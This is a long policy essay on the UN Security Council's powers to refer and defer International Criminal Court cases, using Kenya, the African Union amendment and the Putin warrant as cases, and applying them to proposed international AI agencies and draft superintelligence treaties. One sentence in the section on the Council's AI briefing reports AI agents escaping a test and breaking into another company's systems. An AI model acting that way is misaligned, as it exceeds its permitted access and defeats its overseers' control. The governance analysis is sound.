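
After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, fighting between supporters of the rival parties killed more than 1,000 people. The Prosecutor opened an investigation in 2010 without a referral from the Council, and the next year the judges summoned six suspects. Kenya's government asked the Council for a deferral, saying it wanted to try the suspects at home. Council members discussed the request privately in March and April 2011 but did not reach agreement.

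Two of the suspects, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, were elected president and deputy president in March 2013. Ruto's trial opened that September. Eleven days later, gunmen from al-Shabaab, a Somali Islamist group, attacked the Westgate shopping centre in Nairobi and killed 67 people. In October an African Union summit declared that no serving African head of state should have to appear before an international court and backed a new request for deferral.

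The argument this time was that Kenya's leaders could not fight terrorism from a courtroom in The Hague. Kenya had troops in Somalia, so the threat was real. On 15 November 2013 the Council voted on a draft that would have suspended both cases for 12 months. It received seven votes, from Azerbaijan, China, Morocco, Pakistan, Russia, Rwanda and Togo. The other eight members abstained: Argentina, Australia, France, Guatemala, Luxembourg, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

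No one voted against the draft, so there was no veto, but it fell two votes short of passing. Those who abstained generally said that the trials did not threaten international peace, and that Kenya should take its practical concerns to the Court's member states. Rwanda's ambassador replied that the great powers had designed Article 16 to protect themselves. He had a point, since the Council had passed Resolution 1422 when there was much less of a threat to peace.

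Later that month, the member states did make a concession to Kenya by changing the Court's rules. A defendant with exceptional duties at the highest level of government could now ask to be represented at trial by a lawyer instead of attending. This met the practical objection without stopping the case.

Both cases later collapsed. The Prosecutor withdrew the charges against Kenyatta in December 2014, saying that she did not have enough evidence and that Kenya's government had not cooperated. In April 2016 the judges ended Ruto's trial by two votes to one, after several witnesses had changed their stories. One of the two judges in the majority cited interference with witnesses and political meddling. The Council's refusal to defer the cases therefore did not secure a verdict, though a year's deferral might have made matters worse by giving the people putting pressure on witnesses more time.

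### The African Union's proposed amendment

After the Council had failed to respond on al-Bashir, the African Union tried to change Article 16. South Africa submitted the proposal in November 2009 on behalf of the African members of the Court. It had two parts:

- A state with jurisdiction over a situation before the Court could ask the Council for a deferral.
- If the Council did not decide within six months, that state could ask the UN General Assembly to take over the decision.

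The first part of the proposal would have changed little, because governments can already write to the Council. The six-month deadline would have mattered much more, because at present a case continues if the Council does nothing. Under the proposal, if the Council had not acted within six months, the government could have turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto and African countries hold 54 of the 193 seats.

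The amendment was modelled on "Uniting for Peace", a 1950 General Assembly resolution under which the Assembly can recommend collective action when a veto has blocked the Council. Van der Vyver objects that the resolution was meant for urgent threats to peace, not for stopping criminal trials. He adds that only the Council can determine that a threat to peace exists, and that Sudan could have used the amendment to request the suspension of its own president's trial.

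The last objection is the most serious. It would apply wherever the suspect controls the government making the request, although the Assembly would still have to agree. The objection about the Council's prerogative is weaker than it looks. The Court has to stop for the Council only because its treaty requires it, and its members could amend the treaty to make it stop for the Assembly too. The Assembly would not need any new power under the Charter.

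The member states never adopted the proposal. They restricted the agenda of their 2010 review conference in Kampala to the crime of aggression and a few uncontroversial changes, and referred the proposal to a working group. In 2015 the group recorded that South Africa had provided no updates. Even with majority support, the amendment would have been hard to bring into force, because seven-eighths of the member states have to ratify a change of this kind.

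### Putin and the peace talks over Ukraine

The possibility of a deferral came up again in late 2025. An American draft plan for peace between Russia and Ukraine included an amnesty for all sides, and the Court had issued warrants for Putin and five other Russians. Deputy Prosecutor Nazhat Shameem Khan told the Associated Press that December that a peace agreement would not end the Court's work. She said the Council could ask the Court to defer a case to make room for an agreement, but this would be only a "temporary stop" (Quell, *ICC prosecutor says Putin warrant won’t disappear*). The Jerusalem Post reported that she called such a request a political process for the Council.

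The deferral would be difficult to pass. Russia itself could vote for it, because the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only in certain decisions outside Chapter VII. But France and the United Kingdom are both members of the Court, and either could veto it. With nine members of the Court on the Council in November 2026, at least three of them would have to vote in favour to reach the required nine votes, even if all six non-members did.

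No draft under Article 16 appears to have reached the Council in 2026. Instead, the member state that was considering hosting Putin put the question to the judges. In their June decision, they held that Article 16 is the only route in the treaty for suspending the Court's proceedings. Peace talks alone do not suspend a warrant, and a host country cannot decide by itself to ignore one. According to Rachidi's Spanish news agency report, *La orden de arresto de la CPI dificulta que la UE acoja*, Austria and Switzerland, both members of the Court, had offered to host talks.

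The judges left one opening, for peace conferences that the UN formally convenes in a member state. If a wanted leader attends in an official capacity, the Court may consider the host's obligations under the UN Charter when it decides whether the host broke its duty to arrest. Maia (2026), in *Can Peace Negotiations Justify Non-Execution of ICC Arrest Warrants?*, stresses that this is not an exception to the duty and that the host must consult the Court first. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2026) said that in practice the leader "might avoid detention, at least in the short term".

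This could reduce the need for a deferral. If a conference convened by the Secretary-General or the General Assembly is enough, a leader might attend peace talks without a vote that France or the United Kingdom could veto. The charges would remain, and the host would still face a risk because the Court would judge its conduct only afterwards.

The United States has taken a different approach to the warrants it objects to, such as Netanyahu's, by asking the Court's members to exempt citizens and leaders of non-member states altogether, according to the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet's report *Trump’tan UCM’ye yetki baskısı*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Role of the International Criminal Court (ICC)* describes the sanctions of October 2026 as an escalation of an American campaign to "dismantle" the Court. A deferral would have given the United States far less than an exemption. It would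 have needed British and French consent and expired after a year.

### Safety valve or political control?

Defenders of Article 16 argue that a war can sometimes end only if a wanted person joins the peace talks, and that someone must be able to put those talks ahead of the trial. The Prosecutor is badly placed to do this. His office's policy since 2007 has been that the "interests of justice", which can be a reason not to proceed, do not include the interests of peace. Gaeta describes academic proposals to read the phrase more broadly, so that the Prosecutor could weigh peace against justice. Mediators would then lobby him to put peace first. Article 16 lets him refer them to the Security Council instead, as Khan did.

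Gaeta also suggested in April 2026 that the judges might delay their requests for arrest to accommodate negotiations. The June decision counts heavily against this because it treats Article 16 as the only way to suspend proceedings.

Critics of deferral argue that a body of diplomats should not be able to interrupt a criminal case, especially a body in which five governments have a veto. They also worry that if a leader can get a deferral by being necessary to a peace deal, he has a reason to keep the war going until someone offers him a deferral.

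Uganda best fits the safety-valve argument. Joseph Kony, leader of the rebel Lord's Resistance Army, entered peace talks with the government in 2006 and wanted the Court to drop its charges against him. The government could not drop them, and the Prosecutor insisted that the warrants stay in force. Kony never signed the final 2008 agreement. The Council did not vote on a deferral, so no one knows whether one would have persuaded him to sign.

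There is reason to doubt it, because Kony would have had to give up his army in return for a promise that lasted 12 months. After that, his freedom would have depended on an annual vote in the Council, and he would have had nothing left to bargain with. The time limit protects the Court from a permanent suspension, but it makes a deferral a poor guarantee for the people whose cooperation it is supposed to secure. A deferral would be more useful for bringing someone to a meeting than for persuading him to disarm.

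There is little evidence that warrants prevent peace talks. Sudan kept negotiating after the Court issued a warrant for al-Bashir, and Putin was able to meet President Trump in Alaska in August 2025 because the United States is not a member of the Court. Warrants do limit where leaders can meet, and they may make some leaders less willing to give up power. But it is impossible to tell from these cases what would have happened without the warrants.

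The Council has not exercised political control over the Court in the way critics feared. It has never stopped a live case, in large part because of Singapore's reversal. In 2004, 2008 and 2013, supporters of a deferral could not get a majority, so under Article 16 the Court remained free to act. Under the 1994 draft, the same disagreements would have prevented the Court from prosecuting al-Bashir unless the Council had consented when it referred Darfur.

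But the Council has not treated requests equally. The United States, a permanent member, is the only government that has secured a deferral. It did so by vetoing a peacekeeping mission, and it had no peace process to protect. The African governments that asked for a deferral could point to a war or a terrorist attack, but they had no comparable way to put pressure on the Council.

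## How an AI agency would differ from a criminal court

Drafters of an AI treaty can learn from the Court's history only if an AI agency would do similar work. Oscar Pearce, a legal researcher at the Australian National University, thinks the two are close enough to compare. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, he imagines a treaty that would stop developers from building AI far more capable than people, for example by capping the computing power they may use, and asks how states would enforce it.

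### Pearce's comparison

Most ideas for checking such a treaty come from arms control, in which inspectors check what governments do with their weapons. Pearce points out that private companies are likely to do much of the work on advanced AI, so a cap would have to bind companies and researchers as well as governments. He regards the Court as the leading example of an international body that enforces duties on persons other than states.

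Pearce is particularly concerned about companies that operate in several countries. A company could train a forbidden model in a country with weak rules and sell access to it everywhere else. Each government can inspect only what happens within its own borders, so the company would profit from work that most of the countries it sells to prohibit. Pearce thinks that an international body would have to oversee such companies and that the treaty should include penalties.

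He suggests borrowing from the Rome Statute both complementarity, the priority the Court gives to genuine national proceedings, and Part 9, which obliges members to help the Court with arrests and evidence. He also wants drafters to study the disputes over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy that the Court has faced.

Pearce acknowledges limits to the comparison. The Court tries people, while an AI treaty would mainly concern companies. Most people would think genocide far worse than exceeding a limit on computing power. The Court is often criticized even for the work it was designed to do, and he thinks governments are unlikely to let an international criminal court judge AI development. He does not discuss the Council's powers to refer or defer.

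The Court's record makes both borrowings look harder. Every member that received al-Bashir had a duty under Part 9 to arrest him, and none did. Complementarity works only if outsiders can tell whether a government is genuinely enforcing the law. That was already difficult when Libya jailed Njeem and then apparently freed him. It would be harder still with AI, because a government that buys a company's models for its army has its own reasons to clear the company of wrongdoing.

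### What two treaty drafts say about the Council

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. It has drafted two treaties that would both ban the largest training runs, require approval for medium-sized ones and provide for inspections to check compliance. The treaties differ mainly in who would be in charge.

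*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website If Anyone Builds It, would create an International Superintelligence Agency with an executive council of 15 governments. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold permanent seats, and ten other members would be elected for two-year terms. The Security Council has the same structure, but no member of the agency's council would have a veto. Each government would have one vote, and most decisions would need only a simple majority, so eight members could order an inspection of an American data centre even if the United States and China both voted against it.

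Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. At first, only those two countries would sit on its executive council. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto decisions by the technical staff. The reasoning is that no agreement can work without these two countries, because most advanced AI development takes place there, and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

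The table sets both designs beside the Court.

| | The Court | 15-seat draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the institution? | All member states, with one vote each | A conference of all parties and a council of 15 | The United States and China, with others possibly joining later |
| Who can approve an inquiry into a suspected breach? | The Prosecutor, with the judges' permission if nobody has referred the situation | A majority of the 15 | The United States and China together |
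| Can one permanent member block an inquiry? | Only one that needs a Council referral | No | Yes, if it is the United States or China |
| What role does the UN Security Council have? | It can refer situations and request deferrals | Governments can appeal to it for action | None in the rules on governance |

In the 15-seat draft, the Security Council is only a place to ask for help. If someone is about to build superintelligence, parties to the treaty may use cyberattacks or even military force to stop them. Except in emergencies, they should first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Such an appeal might achieve little because permanent members can veto the response, as happened after the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the Council in September 2026.

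The 15-seat draft therefore gives the Security Council no power to start or stop an inspection, and neither do the rules that set up the US–China coalition. Anyone who wanted a counterpart to Article 13(b) or Article 16 would have to add it. Both drafts let the agency order a halt to training, but that is a power over developers, not inquiries.

### Past crimes and continuing activity

The Court tries crimes that have already been committed. Abd-Al-Rahman's trial opened about 18 years after his crimes. The delay was terrible for the victims, but the judges could still establish what he had done.

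An AI agency's work would be mostly preventive. Under the 15-seat draft, a government must report a medium-sized training run before it begins and hand over the code. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, a deadline it can extend, the run may go ahead. The agency can ask for copies of the model during training.

An AI agency would also have much less time to act. Both drafts ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, slightly less than developers used for leading models in mid-2025. Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip performs about 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, 1,600 H100s would reach the limit in about a week, and 16,000 in about 18 hours. Real systems run more slowly, but a company could still finish an illegal run in less time than the Council took to refer Libya, its fastest referral.

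The 15-seat draft deals with this by requiring governments to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request. Until then, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The draft relies even more on constant monitoring, because every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in a facility that the government has declared to the agency.

For the Court, an investigation is an exceptional step that someone has to trigger. An AI agency would already be monitoring the declared data centres, so a special inquiry would matter mainly for hidden sites and for countries outside the treaty.

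The rules would also change faster than criminal law can. Under the 15-seat draft, the agency's director-general can lower the limit on training immediately if waiting would be dangerous, and the change lasts 30 days unless the executive council extends it. An inspector could apply the new limit to a training run already under way. The appeal judges' reasoning about Abd-Al-Rahman implies that a criminal court could not fairly convict an engineer for breaking a limit that did not exist when the run began.

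The Court can also act during a conflict. Some governments hoped that the Libya referral would stop the killing at once, and the Prosecutor is investigating the ongoing war in Sudan. But the Court's main tool is the threat of a trial, which may take place decades later. A trial would be a poor remedy once a developer had released a dangerous model, because other people could go on copying and running it after the developer went to prison.

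### Individuals, companies and states

Pearce's strongest reason for looking at the Court is that it can act against someone other than a state. Neither MIRI draft needs this power, because both place the duties on governments, which must control the companies on their territory. The 15-seat draft requires each government to set up a domestic agency that punishes people for conducting banned research.

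The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good precedent for this approach. It binds governments, but its rules have to reach private chemical companies. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States applied them to companies by passing a law in 1998 and issuing regulations to enforce it. An AI treaty could work the same way without giving an international court power over any company.

Whether that is enough depends on how far one trusts the company's government. If the government enforces the rules, Pearce's comparison with the Court adds little. If the government protects the company, the agency can only put pressure on the government itself or turn to others willing to do so. The 15-seat draft allows the agency's executive council to demand extra monitoring, require a country to give up AI hardware and call for sanctions. These measures punish a whole country, which individual criminal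 trials were supposed to avoid.

The draft contains one idea that would involve the Court. In a note, the drafters suggest that governments might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. They admit that they are not well versed in international law, and they misdate the Rome Statute to 1988. The idea would also face Pearce's objection that governments are unlikely to accept criminal jurisdiction over AI development.

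Companies also fit badly into the Court's rules about place and nationality. A company might have its headquarters in California, a data centre in Norway and a research team in London. If Norway and the United Kingdom had joined an AI treaty but the United States had not, the agency could inspect the data centre and interview the researchers, and so investigate an American company without the United States' consent. Article 12 of the Rome Statute created the same problem by letting the Court try Russians for crimes in Ukraine without Russia's consent.

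A referral would be awkward for the same reason. A single training run can use chips in several countries at once, so a referral limited to one country might miss most of the evidence. Referring situations rather than suspects protects against one-sidedness, and a referral that named the company instead would lose that protection.

### Public evidence and secrets

The prosecution in a criminal trial cannot win on evidence that the defence has never seen. Abd-Al-Rahman's lawyers, for example, could challenge the witnesses against him. The Court does keep some information secret, especially to protect witnesses, and Article 72 of the Rome Statute lets a state intervene if disclosure would harm its national security.

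An AI inspectorate would mostly handle information that its owners want to keep secret. Under both drafts, governments would have to give the agency all the code for a monitored training run and supervised access to the data. That code is among a developer's most valuable trade secrets, and for a military model it may also be a state secret. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan.

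The two drafts protect these secrets differently:

- In the 15-seat draft, the agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a breach. It must then give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. After a special inspection, the inspectors tell the executive council only what is relevant to the treaty.
- In the US–China draft, the technical staff share information about declared runs with both governments, so that each can check the other. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building.

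Secrecy would complicate any link between an AI agency and the Council. An agency that briefed the Council twice a year, as the ICC Prosecutor does, would describe one country's technology to 15 governments, including that country's rivals. If it left out the sensitive details, the Council would have to accept its conclusions on trust.

The public would also have less information for judging an AI agency's decisions. Anyone can read why the Court convicted Abd-Al-Rahman. But if an AI agency cleared a company after a confidential inspection, outsiders could not easily tell whether the agency had found nothing or had given in to pressure.

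### Judges and inspectors

The Court's independence depends on keeping its officials separate from governments. The member states elect the judges and the Prosecutor but cannot tell them how to handle a case. They can remove the Prosecutor only on limited grounds, such as serious misconduct. Article 13(b) and Article 16 are controversial because they give the Security Council, a political body, a role in the Court's cases.

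In the MIRI drafts, governments are involved from the start. The executive council appoints and can recall the director-general, and neither draft's rules on the post require misconduct for recall. Inspectors can gather information about a suspected site, but they need the executive council's approval for a special inspection. The 15-seat draft also requires the inspected government to approve the inspectors, although the agency would keep lists of inspectors governments had already accepted.

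The US–China draft goes further by barring a medium-sized training run until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop a British hospital from training a model of that size. Scher and colleagues accept this because they expect little trust between the two powers. Each would rely on its own inspectors and intelligence services, without having to trust an international official.

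An inspectorate may need less independence than a court, because whether a training run used more than 10^24 operations is a question of measurement, and inspectors' findings alone would not send anyone to prison. However, the agency would also have to decide whether a model's behaviour was "worrisome" enough to halt its training, a judgement that leaves plenty of room for political pressure.

A Security Council power would therefore have a different effect on an AI agency. It gives governments influence over the Court, which otherwise excludes them. In the 15-seat draft, it would give the permanent members a second source of influence, adding their five vetoes on the Security Council to five ordinary votes on the agency's own council. If the Security Council could suspend inspections, a government that lost the vote inside the agency could try again there.

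### The Council's briefing on AI

The Council discussed AI in 2023 and 2024. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. Two months earlier, AI agents built by the American company OpenAI had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

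The heads of OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic spoke, as did Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes his view that no member of the Council could contain the threat alone. France argued that AI was making expertise in biological, chemical and cyber weapons easier to obtain. If so, AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security, and the Council could in principle use its Chapter VII powers over it.

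The United States rejected any international control. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development or set up new global structures, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted the Council to share good practice so that countries could build their own expertise, The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports. He also ruled out the kind of body that MIRI proposes, saying that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

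China took the opposite position, at least in principle. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global system of governance based on consensus, with technical standards and emergency plans, to be set up as soon as possible, according to the Russian news site CNews. He accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and said large technology companies should submit to legal regulation.

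Russia's position was closer to the American one. Its representative said that each state should decide its own controls over AI and that governments should conduct international talks by consensus, according to Xinhua. France wanted states to agree on common rules within the UN.

It is hard to know how far China's support can be relied on. China may want international rules because it fears dangerous AI, or because rules might slow the American companies that lead the field. It may also find it easier to call for global governance while the United States is certain to block it. A consensus system would let China hold up any rule it disliked, and Fu's call for one did not commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

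The two governments were more willing to deal with each other directly. That month they also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. This is far less than a treaty, but it fits the US–China draft better than a body under the UN would.

### How three permanent members treat the Court

An AI agency would need the United States and China more than the Court does. The Court can try a Sudanese militia leader without the help of either. An AI agency without them could inspect some foreign data centres that their companies use, but not the main sites where those companies develop their most advanced models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped developing more advanced models, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

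In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the whole Court. Such sanctions forbid Americans to do business with their target, and foreign banks and suppliers often stop as well for fear of losing access to the American market. An AI agency would be at least as vulnerable to sanctions as the Court, because it would need advanced chips and software from the companies it inspected.

In Shenzhen that November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia issued their joint declaration on the jurisdiction of the Court and other international bodies. The three governments agree on little else about international justice. Russia objects to the warrant for Putin, the United States objects to cases against Israelis and Americans, and China objects to interference in countries such as Libya.

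The Court's members disagree on how to respond. Seven are leaving, and some of the others have reportedly suggested exemptions that would meet American objections. The American grace period ends in April 2027, so they have until then to decide.

### Why powerful states turn on a court they did not join

One explanation is that the three governments never joined the Court and cannot direct it, so they have little reason to tolerate it when it threatens them. If so, an AI agency should give powerful states seats and votes, as both MIRI drafts do. But the permanent members already have more influence over the Court, through the Council, than most of the Court's members do. This influence has not won them over, perhaps because none of them can use it alone to stop a case. By this reasoning, only an individual veto would satisfy them, and the United States and China could then each block inspections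 of their own companies.

Another explanation is that powerful states accept a court that tries other people, and object only when it pursues their own citizens or allies without consent. The votes in the Council support this. The United States let the Darfur referral pass and voted to refer both Libya and Syria, and Russia and China voted for the Libya referral. The United States has also objected since 1998 to the Court's power to try nationals of non-member states. An AI agency could avoid this dispute by inspecting only countries that had joined, but it would then have no power over a company in a country that stayed out.

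American opposition may also depend on who is in office. American policy towards the Court has changed with each president, and the current administration is hostile to international regulation in general. Kratsios's speech had nothing to do with the Court, and the Shenzhen declaration covered other international bodies too. If this is the main reason, a later American government might accept an agency that this one would reject. But China would have little reason to accept inspections in return if American participation depended on the next election.

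The explanations overlap, and the evidence best supports consent as the cause of the dispute with the United States. The coming months may test this. If the Court's members exempt the citizens of non-member states and the United States then lifts its sanctions, the dispute was probably about consent. If the United States keeps up the pressure after getting the exemption it asked for, it objects to having an independent court at all.

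## Should an AI agency accept inquiries started by the Council?

If an AI agency inspected only its own members, a company could avoid inspection by moving a data centre to a country outside the treaty. The drafters could address this by copying Article 13(b) of the Rome Statute and having the agency open inquiries at the Council's request.

AI proposals that mention the Council tend to copy the nuclear system rather than the ICC. In that system, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and then reports breaches to the Council. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI models that anyone can download, would send serious or repeated violations to an enforcement body in the same way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for controlling the computing power behind AI, describes nuclear enforcement similarly and uses North Korea, which announced in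 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear treaty, as the test case. In the nuclear system, the Council mostly decides how to respond to a breach, whereas Article 13(b) lets it decide which events to put before the investigators.

### Three versions of the clause

A treaty could give the Council's request one of three effects.

| | Optional request | Mandatory file | Binding order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the agency do? | Consider it, like a tip from anyone else | Examine the evidence and report back with reasons | Carry out the inspection that the Council describes |
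| When can it stop? | At any time | Once it has found too little to go on | When the Council is satisfied |
| Who decides the findings? | The agency | The agency | The agency, on questions set by the Council |
| Closest precedent | Complaints that the public sends to the Court's Prosecutor | Article 13(b) | The Council's 1991 instructions on Iraq |

The Iraqi precedent is Resolution 687, which the Council adopted at the end of the Gulf War. In it, the Council asked the head of the IAEA to inspect Iraq's nuclear sites immediately and to submit a plan within 45 days for removing or destroying anything usable in a weapon. The Council called this a request, but the resolution left the IAEA little to decide.

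Whichever version the drafters chose would bind only the agency. The inspected country's duty to admit inspectors would come from the Council's resolution, so the Council could combine even an optional request to the agency with an order to that country. The agency would not need to accept binding orders from the Council to get this help.

A different advantage of the mandatory file is that governments could not quietly drop it. Under the draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, any member can ask for a special inspection, but the agency's 15-seat executive council can decide that "no further action is warranted". If the Security Council's requests were optional, eight governments on the executive council could drop one without explanation. If they were mandatory, the agency's staff would have to look at the evidence and give reasons for closing a file.

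### The argument for a Council route

The argument has four premises:

1. Someone may build dangerous AI in a country that has not joined the treaty, where the agency has no rights.
2. The Council can order that country to admit inspectors, because almost every country belongs to the UN.
3. Governments will find it harder to dismiss an inquiry that the Council has asked for.
4. The agency will still reach its own conclusions, so it gives up little in return.

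### Reaching countries outside the treaty

The Darfur referral shows that the Council can extend a treaty body's reach. Without it, the Court could not have tried and convicted Abd-Al-Rahman.

An AI agency would face a difficulty that the Court did not. A country outside an AI treaty breaks no rule when one of its companies trains a model above the treaty's limit, so inspectors could measure the training run and test the model but could not find a breach.

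The Council could get round this by imposing the limit itself. It has made rules for all states before, notably in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires them to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. For now it shows no sign of doing so for AI. Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* reports that Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, the Latvian ambassador who held the presidency in November 2026, said the Council did not intend to create global AI rules and that this task belonged to the General Assembly.

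An inquiry can be useful without finding a breach. The UN commission on Darfur established facts and left others to act on them. An AI agency could report how large a training run was, what the model can do and who has copies. The Council could then decide whether that threatened peace.

The agency could also learn a good deal about non-member states without the Council, although it would have no right to enter them. The 15-seat draft allows its executive council to ask these states for information, encourages members to use satellites and other intelligence against them, and protects whistleblowers who report hidden data centres.

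### Getting inspectors through the door

Pearce warns that even a demanding AI treaty could prove "toothless" if it could not compel third parties to cooperate. Only the Council can compel countries that have not joined, so the argument for accepting its inquiries depends mostly on this premise, which the record supports less than any of the others.

In 2005 the Council ordered Sudan and the other parties to the Darfur conflict to cooperate with the Court. In June 2026 the Prosecutor reported that his office had limited or no access to the places it needed to see. Investigators could not examine crime scenes or recover physical evidence there, according to Security Council Report's briefing *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Over the previous six months the office had sent the Sudanese government four requests for help. The government answered two positively. Another contained too little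 information to carry out, and the last was still pending after government offices reportedly moved to Khartoum. War explains some of these obstacles, but a country that wanted to hide a training run could create obstacles in peacetime too.

Iran is a closer comparison, because the dispute there is about inspectors. The IAEA withdrew its staff by the end of June 2025, after military attacks on the country began. In October 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that inspectors had been ready to return for months, but that Iran had given them access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) reports that they still could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Grossi said Iran was legally obliged to grant access, but inspectors had still not been let into the other sites.

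Iraq is the best example on the other side. Inspectors entered the country in 1991 and, despite repeated obstruction, uncovered and dismantled a secret nuclear weapons programme. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the Council kept severe sanctions in place to make it comply. Even then, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto powers in AI governance, detecting the programme depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Iraq had also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the case shows how to get inspectors into a country but not how to extend a treaty to states that haven't joined it.

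An order can still help when the country concerned refuses to obey, because it gives other governments legal grounds to put pressure on that country and its suppliers. The Council missed this chance over Darfur, where it only urged outside states to help. In an AI case, it could order every state to hand over records of chip sales and rented computing power. Most of the useful evidence might then come from countries with no reason to hide it.

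The Council can also authorise inspections outside the territory of the country that refuses. It has allowed states to inspect ships on the high seas off Libya if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the arms embargo, as Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) explains. A similar power could help intercept illegal shipments of AI chips, although chips are small and easy to send by air.

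### Political weight

The Council's backing may have helped the Court early on. The judges issued their first warrants in the Libya case four months after the Council's unanimous vote, and nobody could say that the Prosecutor had picked the country himself.

That support did not last. China voted to refer Libya and now objects to the Court's work there. The United States traditionally supported the Darfur cases, but Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio launched a campaign to "dismantle" the Court in July 2026, the same week that the Deputy Prosecutor briefed the Council on Darfur. Governments seem to judge the Court by its latest case, regardless of how they voted earlier.

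The Council's views might also carry less weight on AI than on mass killing. In December 2025 four of its members issued a cautious statement on AI and security. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, says the caution reflected disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

The Council could correctly reply that requesting an inquiry is different from governing a technology, but a government under investigation could easily blur the difference.

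### The agency's own judgement

The Court has a good record of even-handedness in inquiries started by the Council. It pursued suspects on both sides in Darfur and in Libya's later civil war, and did not need the Council's permission to do so. The main exception is NATO's bombing of Libya, for which the Prosecutor charged no one.

But an AI agency might lack the protection that the Rome Statute gives the Court's officials. In the 15-seat draft, the Security Council's five permanent members also sit on the agency's executive council, which approves special inspections and can recall the director-general by a two-thirds vote. If they requested an inquiry through the Security Council and then voted on it in the executive council, the agency's judgement would not be very independent of theirs. It would be independent only if the treaty let the staff examine the evidence and close the inquiry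 on their own authority.

The Council also sets the geographic limits of an inquiry it starts. In 2005 it limited the Court's inquiry in Sudan to Darfur, and the Prosecutor can investigate freely, but mostly within that region. In June 2026 a UN fact-finding mission called for the Court's jurisdiction to extend beyond Darfur, because both sides were committing grave crimes elsewhere in Sudan.

### The argument against a Council route

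The first objection is that the Council would start inquiries selectively. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* warns that states with a veto can protect themselves and their allies from referral, and recommends that AI institutions prevent this. The problem is worse for AI than for atrocities because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both hold vetoes, so the Council would not direct an inquiry at the most important sites.

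A Council route could still be a useful supplement to the treaty if those two countries had joined it and so accepted inspections. They would then want a way to investigate everyone else, since Scher and colleagues estimate that other countries could catch up within a couple of years. If the two had not joined, the Council could not make up for their absence.

Exemptions are a more serious problem for inspectors than they were for the Court. The exemption in the Darfur referral did not distort Abd-Al-Rahman's trial, because the judges could establish what he had done without examining the conduct of peacekeepers. But inspectors measuring a training run have to count all of its operations. Suppose a company used 1.2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth more than the limit in both draft treaties, and did half of the work on chips rented from a foreign cloud company. If the Council exempted the cloud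 company, the inspectors could count only 6 × 10^23 operations and would report a run well below the limit.

Defenders of the exemption can point out that it secured the American abstention over Darfur, and that there would have been no trial without it. A partial referral may well be better than none for a court, but it could be worse than none for an inspectorate, because the agency might publish a false assurance.

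Inquiries that the Council starts but does not fund would strain an AI agency, as they have strained the Court. An inspection costs far less than a trial, but the cost of many inspections adds up. Grossi told the Council that IAEA inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field in the previous year, at over 1,400 sites. The 15-seat draft would at least give the agency a steady income from compulsory contributions based on the UN's scale. Members would still be paying for inquiries chosen partly by governments that had not joined.

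If states refused to cooperate with an inquiry and the Council did nothing, the agency's reputation would suffer more than the Council's. In July 2025, three months before the first Darfur conviction, Sudanese lawyers called the Court's record a "chronic failure", according to Radio Dabanga's *Sudanese lawyers slam ICC prosecutor’s report*. They had reason to be angry, but the Council had ignored years of reports about governments that would not cooperate with the Court. A country that shut out AI inspectors without consequence would also show others that they could do the same.

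A refusal to cooperate is more damaging after a Council order, because no higher authority is left to appeal to. This is true even if an agency would also meet refusals without the Council, as one could argue from the fact that the Court's own members let al-Bashir travel freely.

The last objection is that many governments distrust the Council. African governments resented it for sending Sudan to the Court while protecting its own members, and countries with similar grievances might hesitate to join an agency that took instructions from it. A link to the Council would not reassure the United States much either. When the General Assembly approved a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that her country would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies open to the influence of authoritarian governments, according to AP (2026),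 and China and Russia each hold a veto on the Council.

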